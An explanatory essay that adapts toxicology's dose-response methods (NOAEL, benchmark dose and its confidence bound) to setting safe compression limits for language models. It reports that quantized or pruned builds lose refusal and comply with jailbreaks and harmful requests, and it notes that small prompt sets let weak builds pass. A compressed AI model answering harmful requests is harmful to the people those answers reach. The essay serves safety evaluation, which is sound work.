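# Setting safe compression limits for aligned language models with dose-response methods from toxicology

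## What is a compression limit, and what could toxicology add to it?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text, and its behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers called weights or parameters. Compression means making a trained model smaller or cheaper to run. A compression limit is a rule about how far compression may go, such as storing each of a model's weights in no fewer than 5 bits or removing no more than a fifth of them. For decades, toxicologists have set similar limits on how much of a chemical a person may take in each day, and they have developed methods for deriving those limits from experiments. The question is whether those methods could also justify a limit on compression.

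### How people compress models

The main reason to compress a model is to save memory. A model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 14 gigabytes, which is more than most phones and many laptops have available. At 4 bits each, the same weights take up 3.5 gigabytes. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also cites savings in computation and energy, and describes quantization as one of the most prominent ways to reduce all three.

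Quantization means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. Four bits can represent 16 values. Suppose the weights in one block of a model lie between −0.8 and 0.7. Sixteen evenly spaced values cover that range in steps of 0.1, so a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.2, an error of 0.037. Eight bits give 256 values in steps of about 0.006, and the same weight becomes 0.235. Each error is small, but nearly every weight has one. The file must also store the range of each block, which is why a "4-bit" model usually takes slightly more than 4 bits per weight.

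Some methods round the weights after training (post-training quantization). Others keep training the model while rounding, so it can adapt to the coarser numbers (quantization-aware training). Either kind may use a small sample of text, called the calibration dataset, to guide the rounding. Engineers can also quantize the KV cache, the model's working memory of the text so far, without changing the weights.

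Pruning sets some weights to zero. For example, if a model has ten weights of 0.41, −0.03, 0.22, −0.57, 0.08, 0.35, −0.19, 0.62, −0.28 and 0.11, pruning 20% of them by magnitude, the simplest rule, zeroes the two closest to zero, −0.03 and 0.08, and leaves the other eight unchanged. Wanda, a popular refinement, also factors in how strong a signal each weight usually receives. Unstructured pruning can put the zeros anywhere, while a semi-structured pattern such as 4:8 puts exactly four in every run of eight weights, which suits some hardware better. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) puts pruning and quantization on a single scale of compression rate, where removing half the weights and storing them in 8 bits each count as 50%, and 4-bit storage counts as 75%.

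Distillation trains a small new model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. Suppose that after the words "I'm sorry, but I" the teacher gives a probability of 0.90 to "can't", 0.06 to "don't" and 0.04 to "won't", while the student gives 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. A common measure of the gap, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

0.90 ln(0.90/0.70) + 0.06 ln(0.06/0.20) + 0.04 ln(0.04/0.10) ≈ 0.117.

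Training adjusts the student's weights to shrink this gap over many such passages. If the student reached 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05, the gap would be about 0.002.

A build is a compressed copy of a model, made with a given method and settings. The original usually comes in FP16 or BF16, which are both 16-bit number formats. INT8 and INT4 builds store each weight as an 8-bit or 4-bit integer, plus a scale for converting it back. FP8, NF4 and NVFP4 are other 8-bit and 4-bit formats, whose values are not evenly spaced. People who run models on their own computers mostly use GGUF, the format of the program llama.cpp, which offers many compression levels. Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Report 134-137*, a set of test results published online, lists the usual levels as Q8_0, Q6_K, Q5_K_M, Q4_K_M, Q3_K_S and Q2_K. The digit after Q is the approximate number of bits per weight, K marks a family of quantization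 methods, and S and M stand for small and medium variants.

### Alignment, refusal and the untested copy

A model that has only learned to predict text will continue a request for bomb-making instructions much as it would continue a request for a recipe. Developers therefore add alignment training, which adjusts the weights so that the model behaves as they intend. In instruction tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Direct preference optimization learns from the same kind of comparison more directly. The effect can be large. *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (2024) reports that Falcon 11B scored 64.4% on a safety benchmark before preference training and between 66.4% and 99.9% after it, depending on which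 of eleven variants was used.

Alignment also includes qualities such as honesty and fairness, but researchers measure refusal most, largely because they can count it. They send the model a fixed list of harmful requests and record how many it declines. One such list, Do-Not-Answer, contains 939 requests. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) uses it alongside three other test sets and has a second model classify the responses. Researchers report either a refusal rate or an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The two rates do not always add up to 100%, because a badly damaged model may produce gibberish. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tests a model at four levels of pruning and one of quantization, therefore counts incoherent output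 separately.

Refusal may not survive compression. Chen and colleagues point out that even slight further training can weaken it, and that quantization changes the weights more than such training does. The developer who ran the safety tests is often not involved in the compression. Anyone can quantize a model once its 16-bit weights are published, and a company that serves the model to customers may do so to save money. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou report in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* that quantizing the KV cache is now a production default in serving software. Prasad and Pal (2026) observe in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* that safety evaluations usually treat such choices as fixed implementation details.

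Ordinary quality checks, such as accuracy tests, can miss a loss of safety caused by compression. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), the INT4 build of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, lost 1.7% on a test of medical knowledge and 17.8% on refusal of harmful medical requests.

Some developers test their compressed copies. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates of 88.9% for the BF16 original, 89.7% for the FP8 build and 88.5% for the NVFP4 build, and the share of harmless requests answered also barely changed. These results are good evidence about those two builds, but much weaker evidence about a 3-bit copy that somebody else might make later. A limit would be most useful for copies of that kind.

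### How toxicologists set a limit

The *IRIS Glossary* of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defines a dose as the amount of a substance available to act on the body after crossing the body's outer boundary. A response is the share of subjects that show a specified change, or the size of that change. An adverse effect is a change, impairment or injury that affects how the whole organism performs, or makes it less able to withstand a further challenge.

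Suppose a toxicologist gives four groups of 50 rats a chemical every day for two years, then counts the rats with liver damage.

| Daily dose (mg per kg of body weight) | Rats with liver damage | Share | Extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 50 | 4% | 0% |
| 10 | 2 of 50 | 4% | 0% |
| 30 | 5 of 50 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 | 25 of 50 | 50% | 48% |

The last column shows extra risk, which accounts for the rats that would have fallen ill anyway. It is the increase in the share harmed, divided by the share unharmed at zero dose, or (P(d) − P(0)) / (1 − P(0)), where P(d) is the share harmed at dose d. At 30 mg it is (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.96, or about 6%.

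The toxicologist uses these counts to pick a reference point, the dose used to derive a limit. The older choice is the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose with no statistically or biologically significant harm. Here it is 30 mg, since chance could easily explain the difference between five sick rats and two. The lowest-observed-adverse-effect level (LOAEL), the lowest tested dose with significant harm, is 100 mg.

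The newer choice starts from a curve fitted to all four groups. The benchmark dose (BMD) is the dose at which that curve reaches a small change in response, called the benchmark response, which is chosen in advance. For a benchmark response of 10% extra risk, a smooth curve through these counts gives a BMD of just under 40 mg. Toxicologists usually use the lower confidence bound on that dose, the BMDL, as the reference point.

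Toxicologists set the limit well below the reference point. They divide the reference point by uncertainty factors, which allow for differences the study did not test. Conventionally, they use a factor of 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and another factor of 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. A NOAEL of 30 mg per kg per day then gives a limit of 30/100, or 0.3 mg per kg per day.

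In practice, setting a limit takes more judgement. EPA's *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993) works through a hypothetical 90-day study of rats at 0, 1, 5 and 25 mg per kg per day. At 5 mg the rats gained 2% less weight than the controls. The assessors judged this difference statistically significant but not biologically important, so 5 mg became the NOAEL. At 25 mg the rats gained 20% less weight and had enlarged, fatty livers, so that dose became the LOAEL. The assessors used the two factors of 10 and added a third because the study was short. They then multiplied by a "modifying factor" of 0.8 because the groups were large, at 250 animals each. This gave a limit of 5/800, or about 0.006 mg per kg per day. EPA dropped the modifying factor in 2004; without it the limit would be 0.005.

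EPA presents the result as an estimate whose uncertainty may span a factor of ten, so it does not automatically treat a dose below the limit as acceptable or a dose above it as harmful. Such a limit is defensible because a critic can see each decision behind it (the choice of harm, study, reference point and factors) and dispute each one separately.

Toxicologists still disagree about which reference point to use. The UK Committee on Toxicity's *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) dates the first official safe dose based on a BMD to 1995, for methylmercury. It reports that EPA, the European Food Safety Authority and the joint expert committees of the UN's food and health agencies now all prefer the BMD where the data allow it. The Committee on Toxicity recommends using the BMD alongside the NOAEL for now, partly because many existing studies have too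 few well-spaced doses to fit a reliable curve, a problem that compression studies share.

### From rats to builds

The parts of a dose-response study seem to have direct counterparts in compression. A set of harmful prompts replaces the group of rats, and the amount of compression replaces the dose. The 16-bit original is the control, and the response is the share of prompts that the compressed model no longer refuses. Fewer bits per weight mean a higher dose, so the limit would be a minimum number of bits per weight.

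Chimeraforge has data in this layout for Llama 1B, a very small model, facing a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusal). The model complied with 0% of the requests at FP16 and Q8_0, 3.3% at Q6_K, 6.7% at Q5_K_M, 0% at Q4_K_M, 33.3% at Q3_K_S and 70% at Q2_K. A toxicologist would recognise the shape but would also see three problems. The response falls back to zero at Q4_K_M, which Chimeraforge attributes to small samples. Most of the rise happens between two neighbouring compression levels, with no measurement in between. It is also unclear whether the steps from Q6 to Q5 and from Q3 to Q2 are equal on any scale.

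Toxicologists test rats because they cannot ethically poison people. They rely on a premise described in the National Academies' *Building Confidence in New Evidence Streams for Human Health Risk Assessment* (2023), that harm in mammals is an adequate guide to possible harm in humans unless there is evidence to the contrary. But anyone who has a build can test it directly, so the factor of 10 for differences between rats and people has no obvious counterpart. The best reason to derive a limit anyway is that builds are numerous and many of the people who make or run them will never test refusal. Their limit would have to be extrapolated from the builds, prompts and perhaps models that somebody did test, and toxicologists use uncertainty factors to cover that sort of extrapolation.

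As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a benchmark dose to model compression, although toxicology's vocabulary has spread. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) plots dose-response curves for quantized models, but the dose is the strength of steering, a technique that changes a model's output by altering its internal signals as it runs. Quantization is only a background condition, and the curves keep broadly the same shape at FP16, INT8 and NF4. Other researchers have reported that biased answers become more common as the bit count falls, and have fitted a regression to the trend. This is a step towards a benchmark dose, but it does not set a limit. Using toxicology's methods to set a compression limit is therefore a proposal to be assessed rather than an established practice.

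## Can "no significant loss of safety" serve as a limit?

The simplest compression limit would copy the NOAEL. A tester would compare several builds with the original, find the most compressed one whose refusal rate has not changed significantly, and allow compression up to that point. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) already uses this reasoning. It studied three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and recommends 8 bits where memory allows, because no 8-bit build shifted a rate significantly. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) proposes a similar rule, a "conservative review floor" of Q5_K_M. Toxicologists have criticised the NOAEL since at least the 1980s, and most of their criticisms apply to compression too.

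### How toxicologists find a NOAEL

Toxicologists compare each dosed group separately with the controls. For counts of sick animals, they often use Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability (p) that chance alone would split the sick animals between the two groups at least as unevenly as observed. By convention, a p below 0.05 is significant. In the rat study described earlier, p is 0.44 at 30 mg and far below 0.001 at 100 mg, so the NOAEL was 30 mg.

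If every dose tested has a significant effect, there is no NOAEL, and toxicologists may instead divide the lowest dose by an extra uncertainty factor, which can be as large as 10 at EPA. If no dose has a significant effect, the highest dose tested becomes the NOAEL. A team that tested only 8-bit and 4-bit builds and found no significant loss of safety would therefore set the limit at 4 bits.

*Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022), written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), points out that choosing a NOAEL depends on expert judgement as well as statistics, and that different assessors may choose different NOAELs from the same study.

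### What is wrong with it

A NOAEL can only be one of the doses the study tested. A smooth curve through the rat results suggests that about 7 of 50 rats would fall ill at 40 mg and about 13 at 60 mg. If the toxicologist had tested 40 mg instead of 30, the difference from the controls would still not have been significant (p = 0.16), and the NOAEL would have been 40 mg. With 60 mg instead of 30, the difference would have been significant, and the NOAEL would have dropped to 10 mg. The same chemical could have a NOAEL of 10, 30 or 40 mg, depending on the doses tested. Likewise, a study of 8-bit and 4-bit builds can set a limit of 8 or 4 bits, but not 5.

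The NOAEL also depends on the size of the study. According to EPA's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012), if none of six animals in a group falls ill, the true rate of illness could still be as high as 49%. With 50 animals, the figure is 7%. Small studies therefore miss effects that larger ones would find, and their NOAELs tend to be higher. *Benchmark dose (BMD) modeling* (2018) compares two imaginary studies in which the same share of animals responds at each dose. With 10 animals per group, the response at 100 mg per kg is not significant, so the NOAEL is 100 mg per kg. With 50 per group, that response is significant and the NOAEL falls to 50 mg per kg. Because larger studies tend to produce stricter limits, a manufacturer has a reason to run a small one, and a developer who hopes to release a heavily compressed model has the same reason to test it on few prompts.

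Some harm occurs at the NOAEL, and the amount varies. EPA cites simulations and re-analyses of older studies in which the true response at the NOAEL, beyond that in the controls, averaged about 5 to 20%, depending on the design. For yes-or-no outcomes, More and colleagues put the average near 10% and warn that an undetected effect can be larger. Two chemicals with the same NOAEL may therefore do different amounts of harm at that dose. "No significant loss at 4 bits" is also hard to compare between models if one team used 100 prompts and another used 1,000, or if one team's measure was less sensitive. When Kaya wrote the first few words of a compliant answer for the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B, an automatic judge found that it continued with harmful content 6.2 percentage points more often than the original did. Based on human labels, the difference was 19.4 points, though with a wide margin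 of error.

The NOAEL also leaves out the shape of the curve. In the rat study, it would be 30 mg whether 15 rats or all 50 fell ill at 100 mg. Xu and colleagues, who quantized the KV cache of eleven models, found similarly large differences between models just past the last safe level. Mistral-7B first failed seriously at 4 bits, where it complied with 15.2% of the requests it had originally refused. Gemma-2-9B first failed seriously at 2 bits, where it complied with 91.8%. Overshooting the limit by one step is therefore far more dangerous for Gemma-2, but the NOAEL does not reflect this difference.

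The most basic objection is that a non-significant result is not evidence of no effect. Chiu (2020), in *Recent Probabilistic and Computational Advances in Dose-Response Assessment*, calls a NOAEL based on significance "fundamentally flawed". In Kaya's results for a third model, Qwen3-4B, the 4-bit build's compliance rate on 400 jailbreak prompts was 3.8 percentage points higher than the original's, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.5 points. This difference was not significant after a correction for the number of tests in the study. Reporting only "no significant shift" would hide the fact that the data are compatible with a rise of 7 points. The correction is good practice for avoiding false alarms, but in a NOAEL it means that the more builds a team tests, the larger a loss has to be before it counts.

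The evidence for Kaya's advice about 8 bits is better than the word "significantly" suggests, because it limits how much the models' rates could have changed. In the main 8-bit tests, the three models' rates moved by only about one point, and for Llama-3.2-3B on jailbreaks the interval ran from 3.8 points less compliance to 1.0 point more.

### How often a test misses a real loss

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful prompts and its 4-bit build refuses 85%. These are the true rates, which a tester would see only with an unlimited supply of similar prompts. The tester sends the same sample of prompts to both and applies an exact McNemar test, as Kaya did. The test uses only the flips, which are prompts that one version refuses and the other complies with. If compression had no overall effect, flips towards compliance and flips towards refusal would be equally likely.

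The chance of missing the fall depends on how many prompts flip, so this example assumes that 8% flip from refusal to compliance and 3% flip the other way, a net fall of 5 percentage points in the refusal rate. It also assumes that the prompts are independent, that every answer is labelled correctly, and that the tester uses a two-sided test at the usual 0.05 level.

With 50 prompts, the tester can expect about four flips towards compliance and one or two towards refusal. Even if five prompts flipped towards compliance and none towards refusal, p would be 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which is not significant. A significant result needs at least six flips, and more than half of all samples of 50 will contain fewer. The test misses the fall 93% of the time with 50 prompts, 50% of the time with 200, and less than 1% of the time with 1,000.

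The table adds a 6-bit build with a true refusal rate of 88% and a 3-bit build with a true refusal rate of 75%, again with 3% of prompts flipping towards refusal.

| Build | True refusal rate | Fall missed with 50 prompts | With 200 prompts | With 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | – | – | – |
| 6-bit | 88% | 99% | 89% | 43% |
| 4-bit | 85% | 93% | 50% | under 1% |
| 3-bit | 75% | 43% | under 1% | under 1% |

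Testers who use fewer prompts will approve more compression. With 50 prompts, a tester will approve the 3-bit build 43% of the time, even though its refusal rate has fallen by 15 points. With 200 prompts, the tester will almost always reject that build but will approve the 4-bit build half the time. With 1,000 prompts, the tester will nearly always reject the 4-bit build and will reject even the 6-bit build more than half the time.

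Other assumptions change the figures but not the pattern. If 10% of prompts flipped towards compliance and 5% towards refusal, the net fall would be the same, but a test with 200 prompts would miss it about 60% of the time. If the two refusal rates came from different sets of prompts, as when someone compares two published rates, a standard test of two proportions would miss the fall about 67% of the time with 200 prompts and 8% with 1,000.

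Published evaluations cover much of this range. Xu and colleagues used a set of 63 prompts and AdvBench, which has 520. Under the table's assumptions, the smaller set would miss a 5-point fall roughly nine times in ten, and AdvBench would miss it about one time in eleven. In Kaya's tests, a copy of Qwen2.5-3B containing the 4-bit build's rounding errors gave harmful continuations only 0.7 points more often than the original on 150 prompts, but 4.8 points more often on the full set of 562, where the interval for the difference excluded zero.

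A very large test has the opposite problem, because even a very small loss can be statistically significant. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) compares models prompt by prompt with a one-sided version of the same test. It detects a fall in accuracy of only 0.79% in a model with a quantized KV cache, at p = 0.00002. Such sensitivity is useful for finding faults, but if every significant change counted as harm, a tester with enough prompts could rule out almost any compression. A developer would have to decide separately whether a loss of that size matters, because a significance test does not show this.

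### The case for keeping the NOAEL

The strongest recent defence of the NOAEL comes from the Committee on Toxicity, which recommends benchmark dose modelling as a complement to it, not a replacement. Its members accept that modelling uses more of the data and gives a measure of uncertainty, but they have doubts, mostly about practice. Different software packages can give different answers for the same data, and users may not understand how the software reached its answer. Many older studies also have too few well-spaced doses to model, so assessors may choose studies that suit the method over messier ones that contain more information.

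The committee's other recommendations follow from these doubts. It asks for:

- training and guidance, so that assessors understand the software they use;
- case studies that compare the available methods and re-examine past limits based on a benchmark dose;
- new toxicity studies with more dose levels;
- cooperation with other UK scientific committees;
- a check on whether the Food Standards Agency has the staff and tools for the work.

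The committee also responds to the criticism that a NOAEL is mistaken for a dose with no effect. It argues that risk assessors have long known the method's limits, have built their procedures around them, and do not assume that the NOAEL is free of effects. EPA, however, says the NOAEL is typically interpreted as a threshold below which no effects occur. The committee's own background paper quotes the toxicologist Wout Slob, who calls this interpretation "a prominent misconception".

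Even if every toxicologist understands the point, the defence is weaker for compression. Toxicologists usually divide a NOAEL of 30 mg by 100 before anyone relies on it, which leaves room for an effect that the study missed. But someone who reads that 4 bits caused no significant loss will run the 4-bit build with no such margin.

A second defence is that EFSA concluded that limits based on a NOAEL protect people, on average, about as well as limits based on a BMDL, and it has not called for a general review of older assessments. But that average covers many chemicals. In a single study, the two reference points can differ by up to a factor of ten, and sometimes more, for measurements such as body weight. A tenfold difference would exceed the whole compression range from 16 bits to 2 bits, which is a factor of eight.

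More and colleagues make the benchmark dose "unconditional" for EFSA's own assessments, a firmer preference than EPA's. EPA expects to keep needing the NOAEL for data that no curve fits well, but warns that using it does not fix the weaknesses of such data. EPA and the UK committee are therefore closer in practice than their recommendations suggest. *Benchmark dose (BMD) modeling* adds that a NOAEL may be good enough for a screening decision due within a day, and using it that way is also reasonable for a newly released build.

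### When refusal fails only at the last step

The Committee on Toxicity says the NOAEL may be the only option when harm appears only at the highest dose tested. EPA partly agrees. Such data show that the benchmark dose lies between the last two doses, but give little information about where. This problem is worst when the single raised response is far above the level of harm that the assessor wants to locate.

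Gemma-2-9B fits this description closely. With a 3-bit KV cache, it complied with 0.8% of the requests it had originally refused, and with a 2-bit cache it complied with 91.8%. A curve through these results could cross 10% almost anywhere between 3 and 2 bits. A NOAEL of 3 bits is easier to defend. If the 0.8% comes from about 500 refusals, the model complied with about four of those requests, and the true rate is unlikely to be much above 2%. The limit is sound because the test was large enough to rule out a serious loss of safety at 3 bits.

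Other models begin to fail before the last step. Xu and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5-7B began to fail at 6 bits and had lost 90.3% of its refusals by 4 bits, while Mixtral-8x7B declined gradually before collapsing at 2 bits. Kadadekar quantized the weights of six models and used a judge model to label their answers. The largest change in refusal was under 3 points at each level from Q8_0 to Q4_K_M, about 8 points at Q3_K_S and 16 at Q2_K. Kadadekar's direct measure of refusal showed a larger loss at Q3_K_S, 13.6 points for Llama 3.2 1B. A fitted curve is much better suited to results like these, which show harm at more than one level and harm near 10% at one of them.

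Some of the sudden failures may also come from testing only whole numbers of bits. Someone who tests compression can often add intermediate levels, because some methods mix precisions within one build, whereas a toxicologist who inherits a finished study with one harmful dose cannot add another. Kaya, for example, tested a mixture of 4-bit and 6-bit weights that averaged 4.77 bits per weight. Adding prompts also costs less than adding rats. So "no significant loss" is a reasonable fallback for a model like Gemma-2, provided that the tester also reports the number of prompts and the largest loss that the results leave possible, which equivalence tests assess formally. Where a tester can add builds between the last safe level and the first harmful one, there is less reason to stop at a NOAEL.

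## How are a benchmark dose and its confidence bound calculated?

In 1984 the statistician Kenny Crump proposed replacing the NOAEL with a dose taken from a fitted curve, which he called the benchmark dose. Parts of the idea were older. EPA cites a 1961 procedure by Mantel and Bryan that could start from the dose estimated to cause 1% more tumours.

To calculate a benchmark dose (BMD), the assessor chooses an effect, sets the benchmark response, fits one or more curves and checks the fit. The assessor then solves for the BMD and finds its lower confidence bound, the BMDL.

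This section uses a new example study with harm at more than one dose. Four groups of 50 animals receive 0, 10, 30 and 100 mg per kg a day, and 1, 3, 9 and 24 animals fall ill, respectively.

### Choosing the effect and the benchmark response

Most animal studies record many effects. EPA advises assessors to model every relevant one, because the effect with the lowest NOAEL may not have the lowest BMDL. The lowest BMDL usually becomes the reference point, although More and colleagues also let assessors weigh the uncertainty and biological meaning of each result.

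For yes-or-no effects, assessors can express the benchmark response as added risk or extra risk. Added risk is the increase over the background, P(d) − P(0). Extra risk divides that increase by the share unharmed at zero dose, 1 − P(0). If 40% of animals fall ill without any dose, a 10% added risk means that 50% fall ill, while a 10% extra risk means that 46% do, because only the other 60% can be newly harmed. The choice would matter for a language model that already complies with 40% of jailbreaks before compression. The two measures almost agree when the background is low.

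EPA recommends always reporting the BMD for 10% extra risk so that assessors can compare chemicals, but this is not its default for setting limits. Ten percent is close to the smallest effect that most animal cancer studies can detect. Assessors may use 5% or less for severe effects, and often use 1% for data on human populations. The benchmark response can be smaller than any difference that would have been statistically significant in the study, but the further it lies below the observed responses, the more the BMD depends on the choice of curve.

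### Fitting a curve

Toxicologists rarely know the biology well enough to derive the right curve, so they try several standard ones. Four common choices for yes-or-no data are:

| Curve | Share harmed at dose d | Distribution of breaking points |
|---|---|---|
| Quantal-linear | P(d) = g + (1 − g)[1 − exp(−bd)] | Exponential |
| Weibull | P(d) = g + (1 − g)[1 − exp(−bdᵏ)] | Weibull |
| Log-logistic | P(d) = g + (1 − g) / [1 + exp(−a − b ln d)] | Logistic, on a log scale |
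| Probit | P(d) = Φ(a + bd) | Normal |

Here g is the background share, which is harmed even at zero dose. The fitting procedure sets g, a, b and k. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The quantal-linear curve is a Weibull curve with k = 1.

The last column reflects one way to read these curves, in which each animal has its own tolerance and falls ill once the dose reaches it. The height of the curve at dose d is then the share of animals whose tolerances are at or below d. For the probit curve, the tolerances have a mean of −a/b and a standard deviation of 1/b, so a steeper curve means that tolerance varies less between animals.

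The same curve could also come from identical animals that fall ill by chance, with a probability that rises with the dose. This explanation fits the quantal-linear curve well, since each extra milligram then has the same small chance of harming any animal that is still healthy. Researchers can't distinguish the two explanations if each animal receives only one dose. But someone testing compression can send the same prompt to every build to check whether individual prompts consistently fail beyond a particular level of compression.

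Software usually fits the curve by maximum likelihood, which means finding the parameter values that make the observed counts most probable. If xᵢ of nᵢ animals fall ill at dose dᵢ, it maximises the log-likelihood:

ℓ(g, b) = Σ [xᵢ ln P(dᵢ) + (nᵢ − xᵢ) ln(1 − P(dᵢ))]

For the quantal-linear curve, the maximum log-likelihood is −74.56, at g = 0.0168 and b = 0.00615. The fitted curve predicts 0.8, 3.8, 9.1 and 23.4 sick animals, against the 1, 3, 9 and 24 observed.

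A chi-square test checks whether the gaps between predicted and observed counts are larger than chance would explain. Here p = 0.89, so the data give no reason to reject the curve. When assessors try several curves without a prior reason to prefer one, EPA rejects those with p below 0.1, a stricter cutoff than the usual 0.05. It also asks assessors to plot the curve and look for misfits near the benchmark response, because a curve can pass the overall test and still be wrong at low doses.

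### From the curve to the BMDL

For the quantal-linear curve, the extra risk at dose d is 1 − exp(−bd), and the background g cancels out. Setting the extra risk to 10% gives:

BMD = −ln(0.9) / b = 0.1054 / 0.00615 = 17.1 mg per kg

For 10% added risk, the BMD would be 17.4.

To find the BMDL, the software tries lower values of the BMD until the data fit them too poorly. Each trial value D fixes the slope at b = 0.1054/D. The software then finds the background g that fits best with that slope and records the log-likelihood. The result is called the profile log-likelihood:

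ℓₚ(D) = maximum over g of ℓ(g, 0.1054/D)

With D = 15, the log-likelihood is only 0.27 below its maximum, so a BMD of 15 is quite compatible with the data. With D = 12, it is 2.1 below. The BMDL is the value at which the drop reaches 1.353:

ℓ(max) − ℓₚ(BMDL) = 2.706 / 2 = 1.353

The number 2.706 is the 90th percentile of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. In large samples, twice the drop in log-likelihood at the true BMD approximately follows that distribution, so it exceeds 2.706 in about 10% of studies. Half of those studies overestimate the BMD and half underestimate it. Only an overestimate can put the BMDL above the true BMD, so this happens in about 5% of studies, and the BMDL is a one-sided bound with about 95% confidence.

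In the example, the BMDL is 12.9 mg per kg. The same calculation in the other direction gives an upper bound, the BMDU, of 24.0 mg per kg. If many teams repeated the study and the quantal-linear curve were correct, about 95% of their BMDLs would be at or below the true BMD.

### How the BMDL compares with the NOAEL

The NOAEL in this study is 10 mg per kg, because the difference between 3 sick animals and 1 is not statistically significant (p = 0.62, Fisher's exact test), but the difference between 9 and 1 is (p = 0.016). The BMDL of 12.9 mg per kg is higher than the NOAEL and therefore less strict. On the fitted curve, the extra risk at the NOAEL is 6%.

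Either the NOAEL or the BMDL can be the lower, and therefore stricter, reference point. In a large set of studies of harm to unborn animals described by EPA, the NOAEL averaged 0.7 times the BMDL for a 10% effect when researchers analysed the share of affected fetuses in each litter. It was two to three times the BMDL when they counted affected litters instead.

Larger studies affect the two reference points differently. In the next table, only the size of the groups changes. The shares of sick animals stay the same, so the BMD is 17.1 throughout.

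| Animals per group | NOAEL | BMDL |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 12.9 |
| 200 | 10 | 14.8 |
| 1,000 | None | 16.0 |

With 1,000 animals per group, even the lowest dose has a significant effect, so there is no NOAEL. The BMDL rises towards the BMD, and the gap between them shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the group size. A developer who tests more prompts would therefore usually get a more permissive limit with a BMDL, whereas more testing tends to lower a limit based on a NOAEL.

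### When several curves fit

The BMDL of 12.9 is based on the assumption that the quantal-linear curve is right. The other three curves also pass EPA's test of fit but produce different results. The fits below keep the Weibull power k and the log-logistic slope b at 1 or more, which is EPA's usual practice.

| Curve | Fit (p) | AIC | BMD | BMDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal-linear | 0.89 | 153.1 | 17.1 | 12.9 |
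| Weibull | 0.79 | 154.9 | 19.7 | 13.0 |
| Log-logistic | 0.91 | 154.9 | 19.8 | 10.9 |
| Probit | 0.28 | 155.5 | 35.9 | 29.6 |

The probit curve's BMDL is higher than the quantal-linear curve's BMDU. The probit curve has no separate background term and bends too little at low doses, so it predicts about 6 sick animals at 30 mg, where the study found 9. With 50 animals per group, chance could explain that gap. With 200 per group and the same proportions of sick animals, the p-value would fall to 0.006 and the assessor would reject the curve. Larger studies therefore narrow each curve's interval and help assessors reject curves that fit poorly.

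Under EPA's 2012 guidance, assessors select a single curve. They discard curves that fit badly, then compare the remaining BMDLs. If these are "sufficiently close", they use the curve with the lowest Akaike information criterion (AIC). The AIC is −2ℓ plus 2 for each fitted parameter, so it is lower for curves that fit well with few parameters. If the BMDLs are too far apart, assessors may take the lowest as a reasonable conservative estimate. EPA sets no number for "sufficiently close" and calls these last criteria "somewhat arbitrary". In this example, the curve with the lowest AIC has a BMDL of 12.9, and the lowest BMDL is 10.9.

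The choice of curve can matter much more. In one of EPA's own examples, groups of 45 to 50 animals received doses of 0, 8, 21 and 60, and 1, 6, 15 and 20 animals were affected, respectively. Three distinct curves passed, with BMDs from 6.4 to 9.2 but BMDLs of 1.7, 5.2 and 6.9. The curve with the lowest AIC gave a BMDL of 5.2, but EPA preferred 1.7 because the BMDLs were so far apart.

An interval calculated from one selected curve leaves out the uncertainty about which curve is right, because the calculation assumes that curve was known in advance. EFSA instead recommends combining the curves, a method called model averaging. It recommended a conventional form of averaging in 2017, and More and colleagues replaced this with a Bayesian form in 2022.

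A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution for each unknown quantity, which describes what values are plausible before the study. Combining the prior with the likelihood gives a posterior distribution, which describes what values are plausible afterwards. Each curve has its own posterior distribution for the BMD. EFSA's software weights these distributions by how well each curve explains the data and combines them into a mixture. The 5th percentile of the mixture is the BMDL and the 95th is the BMDU.

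A simpler, non-Bayesian method weights each curve in proportion to exp(−AIC/2). In the example, this would give the quantal-linear curve 47% of the weight, the Weibull and log-logistic curves 19% each, and the probit curve 14%, so the probit curve would still affect the answer but not determine it alone.

The Bayesian bound is also easier to interpret. Given the priors and the set of curves, there is a 95% probability that the BMD is above the BMDL. A conventional 95% confidence bound means that, over many repeated studies, the method would give a BMDL below the true BMD about 95% of the time, though people often read it in the Bayesian way.

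The agencies differ less in practice than in their guidance. In 2012 EPA called model averaging promising but not simple to apply, and it has since added a Bayesian version to its software.

### Different rules for measurements

The agencies also differ over continuous data, such as organ weights, which don't directly give a count of harmed animals. EFSA's default benchmark response for these data is a 5% change from the background level, compared with 10% extra risk for yes-or-no data. These figures match the average effects that More and colleagues report at the NOAEL.

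EPA prefers a change that experts consider biologically significant. If experts have no basis for choosing one, EPA uses a shift equal to one standard deviation of the control animals' values, or perhaps half that for severe effects. A shift of one standard deviation produces about 10% extra risk of reaching a value that only 1.4% of controls would reach, roughly comparable to the 10% used for yes-or-no data.

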